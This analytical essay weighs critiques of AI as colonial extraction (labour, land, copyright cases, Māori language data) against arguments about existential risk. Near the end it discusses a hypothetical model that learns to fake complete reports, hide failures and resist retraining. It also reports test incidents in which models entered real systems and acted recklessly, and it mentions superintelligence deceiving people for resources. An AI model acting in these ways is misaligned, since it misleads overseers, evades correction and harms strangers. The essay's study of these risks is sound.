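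Slobodian also disputes the line between colonizer and colonized. More than half of Americans have money in the stock market, directly or through pensions, and technology companies make up a large part of it. Many users therefore profit from the collection of their own data, so he suggests calling them "digital creoles" instead of natives. He partly acknowledges the argument's limits. Founders often hold special shares that leave other investors with little say, and he is writing about rich countries, whereas a Venezuelan refugee who labels images has no such pension. Still, his point weakens any version of the thesis in which all users are colonized alike.

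In their December 2026 reply, Couldry and Mejias agree with Slobodian that capitalism still organizes the world economy and say they are tracing how colonialism led to its present stage. They reduce colonialism to a drive to seize vast assets around the world for an elite and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They apply both principles to the training of language models on the work of writers, artists and musicians, and to AI infrastructure's consumption of land and natural resources. In 2021 they had reserved "data colonialism" for the conversion of life into data for profit. Including land makes their use of the word "colonialism" easier to defend, since data centers clearly use up land, but it also means they are using evidence about land to support a claim about text.

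Gudynas complained about stretching the term in this way. A broad term can help people see that they have a common opponent, but it gives little guidance on remedies. Neighbors of a lithium mine may want the company to pump less brine, whereas a novelist may be happy for a company to copy her book a thousand times if it asks permission and pays her.

### Karen Hao's empire

The American journalist Karen Hao brought the colonial comparison to its largest audience in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI that won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction. According to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), she interviewed more than 90 current and former executives and employees and used company memos and Slack messages. OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after her first critical profile of it, and later withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters.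 She also reported from half a dozen countries, where she met a refugee in Colombia who labeled data for pennies, a Kenyan contractor who filtered violent text for a couple of dollars an hour, and activists in Chile and Uruguay fighting data centers.

Hao thinks AI companies resemble empires because they take resources, including labor, land, energy and water, and the gains go mostly to a few firms and people in the United States. She told Drilled, a climate news outlet, in October 2025 that they also control knowledge. Before ChatGPT, companies attracted researchers by letting them publish. OpenAI then promoted the idea that openness could be dangerous, other firms also became more closed, and outsiders could no longer check the companies' claims about their own systems. Finally, an empire needs a mission. Hao says executives promise Congress that AI will cure cancer and solve climate change,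 while they offer it to employers as a substitute for hiring workers.

Hao's account of secrecy is the strongest part of this, because it describes a change that researchers lived through and that other people can check. She could make the same point without the word "empire", since an oil company or a railroad trust could have most of the same features. Slobodian, who calls the book tremendously insightful, notes that historians use "empire" for a state that rules different peoples hierarchically. The nearest precedent for a corporate empire is the chartered trading company, which had a monarch's authority behind it. Hao's best story also shows how a company differs from an empire. Residents of Cerrillos, a municipality on the edge of Santiago with a public source of drinking water, fought Google's plan to build a data center there, and she presents this as successful resistance. Chile is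 a sovereign country and can refuse a building permit. A colony could not have done that, although a small municipality may find the power hard to use against Google.

Deck found the imperial argument compelling but thought it often gave way to office intrigue in San Francisco. Critics also caught a unit error that had inflated the figure for one Chilean data center's water use a thousandfold, and Hao acknowledged it in November 2025.

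Hao's language has become stronger. The abstract of *AI Colonialism*, her earlier series for MIT Technology Review, said it would diminish past traumas to claim that the industry was repeating colonial violence. Her book describes OpenAI as leading the way to a "modern-day colonial world order". In August 2026 she restated the case to an Indian magazine, The Caravan. Mahale's *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction* gives her alternative in the headline, that AI systems can be decolonial only if they are local. She had already told Drilled that small systems built for one task, on carefully chosen data, bring clearer benefits at a fraction of the cost. That comparison has become harder to defend because large general-purpose models have since grown far more capable, but her objection to who bears the burdens does not depend on it.

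Hao also often says that empires fall when people rise. Slobodian replies that empires fall for many reasons and that nation-states usually succeed them. He would look to governments, and cites Brazil's push to keep data in the country and its legal fight with Elon Musk's platform X.

### What the courts decided about consent and payment

Judges have had to decide whether AI companies may copy books, songs and pictures without asking, though they have not ruled on whether this is colonialism. In the United States, the answer depends mainly on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A court considers, among other things, whether the copier did something new with the work and whether the copying hurt the market for it.

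The largest payment came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors against the company behind the AI model Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use to train a model on the books and to scan the ones Anthropic had paid for, but not to build a permanent library out of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

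Alsup had left only the piracy for trial, so the settlement should not be read as an admission that training data has a price. Under his ruling, Anthropic could have bought one secondhand copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it without paying the authors anything. The settlement also covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines. An author abroad whose publisher had never registered the book got no share, even if Anthropic had downloaded it from the same pirate site. A critic of extraction could fairly object that payment depended on US registration rather than on how Anthropic had used an author's writing.

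Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same federal district, also ruled for an AI company, but his reasoning was much less favorable to the industry. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors had failed to produce evidence that Meta's models were harming sales of their books. Chhabria thought authors with better evidence would often win, because a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones. This is a more exact answer to the problem of copying than Couldry and Mejias give, because it explains how an author who keeps the book may still lose readers.

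In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a start-up's fair use defense in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* because it had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The tool was a search system that did not generate text, so the ruling applies only indirectly to chatbots.

Since 2019, European Union law has let companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. An author who does nothing has in effect agreed, which is close to what critics mean when they say that companies treat data as free for the taking. But in November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs, that a memorized text counts as a copy, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover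 it.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided that same month, the High Court in London took nearly the opposite view. It held that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Getty had dropped its main claim, which concerned the training itself, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Where a company trains a model may therefore determine which country's law copyright owners can use against it.

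None of these rulings can settle whether the companies were extracting. A copyright court decides whether somebody copied protected expression and whether the law permitted it. To show extraction, a critic has to establish who gained, who bore the burden and whether those people could have refused. Arun observes that law made colonial land seizures and slavery possible, so a finding that training is legal does not make it fair. A finding of infringement, meanwhile, may only show that one large company failed to buy a license from another. Most of the people described in accounts of data colonialism have no copyright claim worth bringing, because copyright does not protect facts about their movements or heartbeat, and they have already agreed to terms covering much of what they post.

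### Who can speak for a language

A people also cannot own a copyright. A broadcaster may own a recording it made, but nobody holds copyright in the Māori language, and old stories are usually out of copyright. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty say a community should still control data about its people, land and culture. The CARE principles, which an international Indigenous alliance published in 2019, put collective benefit and the authority to control data ahead of open access.

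*Data Grab* ends with a Māori-led project in New Zealand to record language and tradition on the community's own terms, an example Arun singles out. Hao had reported on the broadcaster behind it, Te Hiku Media, for MIT Technology Review in 2022. Te Hiku asked speakers to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for Māori and kept control of them under a license based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which allows only uses that benefit Māori people.

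OpenAI released its own speech recognition model, Whisper, later that year. Its technical paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio collected from the internet, more than four times what the volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku's technologists asked where it had come from and who had agreed to its use. They cared less about being paid than about the risk that foreign companies would sell the language back to people whose grandparents had been beaten at school for speaking it.

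In *Scrapyard AI*, Böhlen and Krishna (2026) are skeptical of special outrage over the scraping of Indigenous stories and ask why scraping *Macbeth* or Confucius should not provoke the same reaction. One answer is that no government tried to stamp out English in England, and many companies compete to serve English speakers. Te Hiku's complaint concerns a particular people, a documented history of suppression and a resource the community was already using for itself. It therefore meets Halpern's demand for a specific colonial history, which the Chrome license does not. It is also harder to satisfy than a demand for payment, because a community with the right to control its language data can refuse to sell.

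## How the account is turned against existential risk

A community that refuses to sell its language data has a complaint against AI companies whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Many critics of extraction also argue that warnings about superintelligence help the companies grow, so people who repeat them end up adding to the mining, the badly paid work and the concentration of control.

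### The argument in five steps

Critics usually make this argument in pieces, spread over essays, interviews and policy reports. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, comes closest to making all of it at once. He lectures on digital humanities at University College Cork and was writing for the magazine Noema. Put in order, the steps are:

1. The people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are largely the people building AI.
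2. Their warnings make the product look immensely powerful, which attracts investors and wins government support.
3. The companies spend the money on chips, data centers and larger models.
4. This expansion takes more minerals, energy, labor and data, and leaves a few firms in control.
5. The danger therefore lies in the supply chain and its owners, and not in a machine that might escape control.

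The first four steps are empirical claims that a researcher could check against speeches, funding rounds, government budgets and purchasing records. None of them depends on AI being weak, because a company can raise money on a true warning. If a chemical firm tells investors that its new explosive could flatten a town, its share price may rise, but people in the town still have good reason to worry.

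The conclusion's first claim, that the supply chain and its owners are dangerous, follows if the harms in step 4 are serious enough. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 supports its second claim, that an escaping machine is not the danger. To support that claim, a critic has to add that superintelligence is impossible or too remote to plan for. Critics who call the power of AI a myth need the same premise in step 2, because if it is false, the investors are right about what they are buying.

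### Who gives the warning

O'Sullivan's main examples are Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who have both warned that AI could be catastrophic while racing to build it. O'Sullivan thinks this lets them pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that would justify enormous investment and light regulation. Musk once wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. O'Sullivan responds by pointing to the air pollution from Musk's own AI company in Boxtown, a largely Black working-class part of Memphis, which he puts at 1,200 to 2,000 tons without giving a period. This shifts attention to the pollution without addressing Musk's claim about AI.

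But O'Sullivan's own history of the idea makes the first step look too simple. The mathematician Irving John Good described machines that design better machines in the 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out much of the theory. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought it to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. None of them had an AI product to sell, and OpenAI was founded only in 2015. It is more accurate to say that executives took up an old warning and gave it a far larger audience. O'Sullivan partly accepts this. He credits the early theorists with clarifying questions about control, and says the trouble is that people in politics and business readily distort such ideas.

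O'Sullivan describes a second way the warning spread. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good through calculation. Its donors have paid for a great deal of research on AI safety, and it encourages its members to take jobs in government and at the leading AI companies. O'Sullivan concludes that the idea spread because a rich movement paid for it, not because experts agreed. This funding may well explain why the subject has so many researchers, but it is a different explanation from salesmanship. The two coincide only where a donor also has a stake in an AI company.

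Karen Hao, whose history of OpenAI compares the company to an empire, treats believers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) as sincere. In an interview with Amy Goodman that The Singju Post transcribed, she divides them into "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Both factions think AGI is possible and coming soon, and conclude that they must control it themselves instead of democratizing it. Hao's argument is harder to dismiss than the claim that the warnings are marketing, because sincere believers can concentrate power as effectively as cynics.

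Hao and O'Sullivan interpret Altman's brief removal from OpenAI differently. The board fired him in November 2023 over concerns about his candor, but he returned within days, after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Hao places the episode in a long struggle between boomers and doomers at the company. O'Sullivan says it was only ever about profit, never about saving humanity. The episode shows that Microsoft's money and the staff's loyalty outweighed the board's authority. But it is poor evidence that nobody meant the warnings about existential risk, since the board members who defied the company's largest funder lost their seats.

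### Whether fear brings in money

*AI's False Gods* (2025), the opening chapter of the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power*, makes the most detailed case for the second step. AI Now, an American policy research group, discusses the promise of AGI before the fear of it. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so large and vague can outrank any objection. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate costs of AI because he thought people were not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. AI Now takes him to mean that the world should build more data centers and leave the problem to AGI. It adds that people who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how those fixes would work.

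According to AI Now, people who fear existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the AI industry. It says they make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed the idea that the United States must keep a dangerous technology out of China's hands. They also draw attention to the systems they oppose, which AI Now calls a Streisand effect.

O'Sullivan thinks safety teams also help their companies because publishing papers on preventing human extinction can make ordinary regulation look trivial. He finds forecasts that AGI will arrive in five to twenty years suspiciously convenient, since that is soon enough to justify spending now but late enough to put off accountability.

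These mechanisms are plausible, but most of the evidence for them concerns hopes for AI rather than fear of it. AI Now reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. An investor can sign such an agreement for the revenue without believing that the product could kill anyone. AI Now also blames talk of an arms race for American export controls, but these controls lost American chipmakers many of their Chinese customers, so they are at best a mixed benefit to the industry.

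Governments were also generous to computing long before superintelligence became a political subject. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which AI Now attributes to hopes of new military capabilities, anxiety about Japan and the prospect of private business. In the 2000s, well before Bostrom's book, Google's lobbyists spent six months negotiating with officials in The Dalles, Oregon, over the first data center the company owned and ran itself. According to Crawford, Google got tax exemptions, guarantees of cheap energy and use of the city's fiber-optic network.

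A better test would be to compare companies that talk about extinction with companies that don't. AI Now lists Meta among the firms that have committed fully to large-scale AI, and Meta has rarely warned of extinction. This suggests that ordinary competition and the promise of AGI can bring in money without such warnings. The warnings could still bring in extra money for OpenAI or Anthropic, but nobody has measured that effect.

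The third and fourth steps have better support. By mid-2025, AI Now could cite the $100 billion that OpenAI and its partner SoftBank had announced for the Stargate data centers. The US Department of Energy had identified sixteen federal sites for rapid construction, and in April the Trump administration had used demand from data centers to justify more coal mining. In *Extractive AI*, Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue that cloud companies now have enough influence over governments and power companies to bring defunct coal plants back into use.

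AI Now argues that companies chose to build on this scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek had matched leading American models with much less computing power, which suggested that the industry could do without some of the construction. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that cheaper AI would greatly increase demand. If he is right, demand for AI drives the construction and mining, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

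### Where the argument needs AI to be weak

In October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* appeared in Noema. It described superintelligent machines as far from reality and a distraction from real dangers. Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru wrote it while working at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after co-leading an AI ethics team at Google. Williams had driven for Amazon, and Miceli had worked closely with data workers in Argentina, Bulgaria and Syria.

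They wrote after a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, a story that reached late-night television. They blamed the distraction on films such as *The Terminator* and on news outlets that chase such stories. Their essay treats executives mainly as employers who benefit from the distraction, whereas O'Sullivan later identified executives as its source.

Williams and colleagues contrast imagined machines with the people who work behind real ones, some of whom earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Moderators in Kenya, working on Meta's behalf, had 50 seconds to judge a violent video, regardless of its length. Some start-ups hired people to impersonate chatbots. A venture capital firm surveyed 2,830 AI start-ups in Europe and found that 40 percent made no meaningful use of AI. The essay also reports that Williams and many of her fellow Amazon drivers buckled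 their seat belts behind their backs, because fastening and unfastening them up to 300 times a day put them behind schedule.

The start-up survey, published in 2019, shows how loosely people were using the label "AI", but it is little evidence of what the best systems could become. The sentience story is even less, because a system can be misaligned without being conscious.

Their proposal has held up better than this premise. They want AI ethics researchers to support workers who organize across borders and to encourage alliances between well-paid engineers and contractors. They think companies fear such alliances, and cite the case of two Amazon designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who helped lead a climate campaign. Amazon threatened to fire them after corporate staff walked out, but did so only when the campaign invited those staff to hear warehouse workers describe conditions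 early in the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled.

Williams and colleagues also argue that companies could not release harmful systems so quickly if they had to stop exploiting workers. If so, anyone who fears superintelligence has a reason to support data workers' unions. The slowdown may be small for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on chips and buildings.

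Writing for the Social Science Research Council in September 2023, Williams and Miceli again argued that any harm from AI, present or future, comes directly from deliberate human decisions by companies in pursuit of profit and power. People do decide to build and sell each system, but misalignment concerns results that nobody chose. A chemical plant can explode when its owner decided only to save money on valves, and preventing another explosion takes engineering as well as prosecution.

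AI Now had stronger evidence for the view that AI was overhyped. It cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Seventy-six percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. AI Now also reported that 84 percent considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for AGI.

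Those answers count against executives who were promising AGI within two years, but they are weaker evidence against the fear of superintelligence. The respondents were judging one route to it, and someone who expects that route to fail may still expect another to succeed. The survey also dates from 2025, and a critic who relies on it now needs newer evidence. AI Now dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a grandly named test of a narrow skill, but by September 2026 models were scoring 94 percent on it, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. AI Now could still argue that problems with definite answers are a poor guide to whether AI can cure cancer.

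Hogan and Lepage-Richer borrow a different argument from Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry. She attributes recent advances to the data and computing power that a few companies have amassed, rather than to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. This is a good argument about who controls AI, but it gives little reassurance about what AI can do. If companies can make systems more capable by buying more chips, they can keep improving them without waiting for a breakthrough.

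### Ideology or priority

Some critics say that present harms should come before existential risk, but Grba (2025) makes the much bolder claim, in *Insidious Imaginaries*, that existential risk is an ideology. Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, treats the academic study of existential risk as part of a "techno-utopian complex" that suits the AI industry. He finds three beliefs in it: transhumanism, the view that technology should be used to improve human bodies and minds; total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. He acknowledges that the field is not uniform and draws on dissenters within it.

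Grba's most telling evidence is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which, as Grba reads it, includes any failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. A fair and sustainable society that stopped inventing things would then belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Anyone who accepts this definition also accepts a particular view of the good life. However, most of the fear about AI does not depend on the definition, because people with no interest in colonizing space also do not want AI to kill them.

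Grba also disputes Bostrom's reasoning. He sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would come up with domination by itself and make it its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require this, since the usual fear is of a system that seeks power as a means to some other goal. O'Sullivan, also a critic of the theory, states this correctly.

Grba's criticism of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries about systems that pursue badly specified objectives, is stronger. Russell wants AI to serve human interests, and Grba asks whose, since people's goals conflict. Grba accepts that engineers could plausibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems they cannot control. He objects that institutions already rely on flawed systems just as recklessly, and that Russell passes over this. But that is a reason to worry sooner, which hardly fits with calling the worry ideological.

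Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue that talk of AGI and existential threats mixes quasi-religious hopes with racially loaded fantasies, and does little except distract people from AI's environmental impact. They say the distraction also protects the industries AI depends on, such as fossil fuels, mining, real estate and the military, though they don't measure how large the distraction is. They are almost as critical of people who want more efficient models and better reporting of emissions, because they think such reforms leave the economic system behind AI untouched.

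Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that the belief is false. Oil companies had commercial reasons to play down climate change, but the temperature record was the reason to reject their claims. Motives matter more when a claim is hard to check, as forecasts about superintelligence are. A listener can reasonably discount what Altman says about the power of his own product, but that is no reason to discount people who make the same forecast and want his company to stop.

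The more modest view is that harms happening now deserve priority over harms that may never happen. O'Sullivan moves between this view and the stronger one. He calls talk of superintelligence a strategy for power, but he also says that his proposals do not depend on whether it ever arrives. He argues that present harms deserve priority because the suffering of a monitored warehouse worker is real and governments already know how to address such harms, by regulating software that manages workers, supporting content moderators and limiting surveillance.

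This case can hold even if AI is powerful, but it depends on some estimate of the risk. O'Sullivan says his opponents let a small chance of catastrophe outweigh present suffering by counting the lives of future generations. If the chance were one in ten over the next few decades, the danger to people alive today would be enough to outweigh that suffering, and a content moderator in Nairobi would have as much at stake as anyone in California. Most of O'Sullivan's proposals for workers, however, are measures like enforcing labor law in warehouses, which don't require any view about superintelligence.

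Two of his other ideas would appeal to people on the opposite side, who fear a loss of control over AI. He suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research.

### Crawford's twins and a third text

The version in *Atlas of AI* doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Near the end of the book, Crawford describes "enchanted determinism", the sense that AI works like magic, so nobody can regulate or refuse it. Its utopian form presents computation as the answer to every problem. Its dystopian form blames algorithms as though they acted independently. The extreme of the dystopian form is the fear of superintelligence, for which Crawford cites Bostrom. She calls the two forms "metaphysical twins" because both attribute power to the technology itself and overlook austerity, racial inequality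 and the exploitation of workers. She objects that people who fear domination by a machine rarely consider how many people computing systems already dominate.

For Crawford, "the real stakes of AI are the global interconnected systems of extraction and power". She does not want to democratize AI, and compares doing so to democratizing weapons manufacture for the sake of peace. She would ask in each case why anyone should use AI at all, and she is encouraged by cities that have banned facial recognition.

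Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three camps where Crawford had compared two. They chose one manifesto-like text for each:

- *The Problem*, which MIRI published in 2025, represents people who fear existential risk.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.
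- The research philosophy that DAIR published in 2022 represents critics of present harms.

The two researchers then asked of each text what future it describes, who wins and loses in that future, what role science and technology play, and how much power people have to change course. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants governments to build an international "off switch". Andreessen trusts markets and treats caution as the enemy. DAIR wants affected communities to help design research and be paid for it, and regards refusing to build a system as a legitimate choice.

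Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents a future of extinction, stagnation under regulators or deeper inequality as settled unless people adopt the author's remedy. By this measure the critics share the fault that Crawford finds in utopians and dystopians. But "deterministic" is a harsh word for a conditional forecast. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. All three texts likewise urge people to act, which would be pointless if nothing could change the outcome.

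The passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote from MIRI weaken the five-step argument more than they weaken MIRI's position. MIRI complains that AI companies are not taking the problem seriously, and its off switch would halt the expansion that critics of extraction object to. MIRI also gives a commercial reason for the danger, saying that companies deliberately build systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful and therefore profitable. Crawford's charge that dystopians locate power solely in the technology does not fit these passages.

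However, one text cannot represent a whole camp. MIRI is at the pessimistic end of its camp, and a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at five percent and wants better testing would not consider the off switch her own position. DAIR's document is about how to conduct research, so it differs from the two predictions about AI partly because it is a different kind of text. The passages quoted from it concern communities and fair pay, not minerals or water, so they represent only part of the extractivist account.

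Oldenburg and Papyshev say that DAIR criticizes both MIRI's panic and Andreessen's triumphalism as distractions, but they quote nothing from the DAIR document to support this, and it is older than both the MIRI and Andreessen texts. The Noema essay by Gebru and her colleagues would have been better evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev also do not report checking whether another reader would have classified the passages the same way. They call their study a snapshot and say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

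Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments set all three visions aside and regulate by experiment. Officials would record the harms that AI causes, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the objection that after a real loss of control, nobody may be able to revise anything. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They leave open whether the comparison holds. It holds only if people would survive the first serious failure and still have the power to change the rules.

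## The reply from existential risk, and positions that accept both concerns

Researchers who fear losing control of AI can accept everything critics report about mines and data workers. They reply that none of it settles whether an AI system will do what people want.

### Two companies

Suppose a company builds its AI system fairly. It pays its data workers a union wage, licenses every book it trains on, and uses solar-powered computers made from recycled metal. The data workers rank the model's reports and tend to favor those that look complete, so the model learns to make its reports look complete, which is often easier than doing the work. While the model is weak, this produces a few invented figures that somebody catches. Later versions can plan months ahead, write software and run the company's accounts, and they still pursue high ratings. The surest way to earn those ratings may now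 be to hide failures and prevent retraining. The company can no longer stop the system, even though it cheated nobody in building it.

A rival company has a model that does what its operators intend and shuts down when they tell it to. Children mined some of the cobalt in the data center's backup batteries, a contractor underpays the people who check the model's answers, and the cooling system draws on an aquifer that a nearby town needs. The town's residents want the company to switch the system off, which it could do but chooses not to.

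The fair company needs better ways to train and inspect its model, while its rival needs a labor inspector and a water authority that have some power over it. Either danger can exist without the other, so evidence that one is serious is not evidence against the other.

The harms of extraction and the danger of rogue superintelligence may share causes. A data worker with ten minutes for each report will catch more invented figures than one with fifty seconds, so decent working conditions could make a model somewhat better behaved. A company racing a competitor also has less time to check its suppliers and test its model.

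The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary separately, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the thesis along with the rest of the standard argument for existential risk. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, disagrees. She told El País in 2024 that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But a system could understand a value without acting on it, just as a fraudster can understand honesty and still deceive people. The thesis is only that high intelligence and harmful goals can occur together, and how likely this is depends on how engineers train the system.

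Kasirzadeh also recounts a thought experiment attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Someone asks a very advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. The catastrophe is extraction without limit, which resembles what critics of the industry describe, except that no owner profits from it.

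### Motives on both sides

AI companies' commercial interest in the claim that AI could cause human extinction is a reason to check whether people outside those companies also make it, and many do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticize technology companies freely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk included academics, politicians and people from civil society as well as company executives. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt the companies' work.

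Industry figures have also dismissed warnings about rogue AI. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. If being useful to a company discredited a claim, Clegg's remark would also discredit the claim that such warnings distract from current problems.

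Swoboda and his co-authors also test each premise of the critics' case. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and his co-authors find no evidence that the warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have prompted both the investment and the worry. Another premise is that the talk lets executives dominate policy debates. Swoboda and his co-authors reply that executives have long dominated such debates in other industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did it by playing risks down.

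The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. An AI system's danger and usefulness both come from its capability, so an AI company might sell more by calling its product dangerously strong, which a cigarette company could hardly do. A 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission is stronger evidence. In it, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that profited from fear of its product would have little reason to do that, although it might want to choose which fears reached the public.

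Uuk is hardly neutral either, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. His paper's evidence deserves the same scrutiny.

### The record since mid-2025

When AI Now argued in mid-2025 that AI was overhyped, it could cite a survey of researchers in support. Evidence since then has gone against that claim.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and running the proof through two separately written checkers without an error. In *Lean verification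 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof the day after its release.

Only three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though it found another new result while trying. In September an internal OpenAI model settled a different problem from the same list, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Scientific American, the model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are fatally flawed.

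Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step of a proof and return the result to the model. No such checker exists for a plan to run a company or overthrow a government, so AI's proofs are not direct evidence that it could take over. But it is hard to keep describing systems that can produce such proofs as too weak to be worth preparing for.

The Riemann proof also shows that people can verify a result well before they understand it. Mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was right because software had checked it, but Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still did not prove the central inequality. No equivalent software exists for checking a model's goals. Researchers have to infer them from what the model does, what it writes while reasoning, and rough measurements of its internal activity.

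Anthropic had to make that kind of inference in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it now called the behavior misaligned. Its tests before release had not revealed anything so serious.

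Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide and no coordination between models, so these were not attempts to escape human control. But the models did real harm to strangers while trying to finish an exercise, which is much closer to what misalignment researchers had predicted than to anything in the literature on extraction. The judgment is so far Anthropic's own, though METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

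### Human error and off switches

A critic could answer, as Williams and Miceli do about harm from AI in general, that human decisions caused these incidents. Somebody left a connection open, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can endanger humanity only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice. Since people already have good reasons to reduce these failings, the argument goes, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues think the argument depends on what counts as a failing. If every decision that contributed to a disaster counts, the argument is true of any technology and gives no guidance about AI. If only certain failings count, somebody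 has to study the scenarios to learn which failings those are.

Another argument relies on the supply chain. Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in Noema in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centers, so it would have reason to preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. They argued that only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and that people would have many chances to stop before they built one. Swoboda and his co-authors reply that a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets and persuade or deceive people into supplying what it needs. The history of mining suggests a simpler reply, that a superintelligence could depend on people without giving them any control, since mine owners have always depended on miners and have often kept them digging without any say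 over the mine.

Stopping a dangerous AI before it is built is more promising than stopping it later. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". He offered this as a reason not to worry, but campaigners for a pause in AI development agree with the advice.

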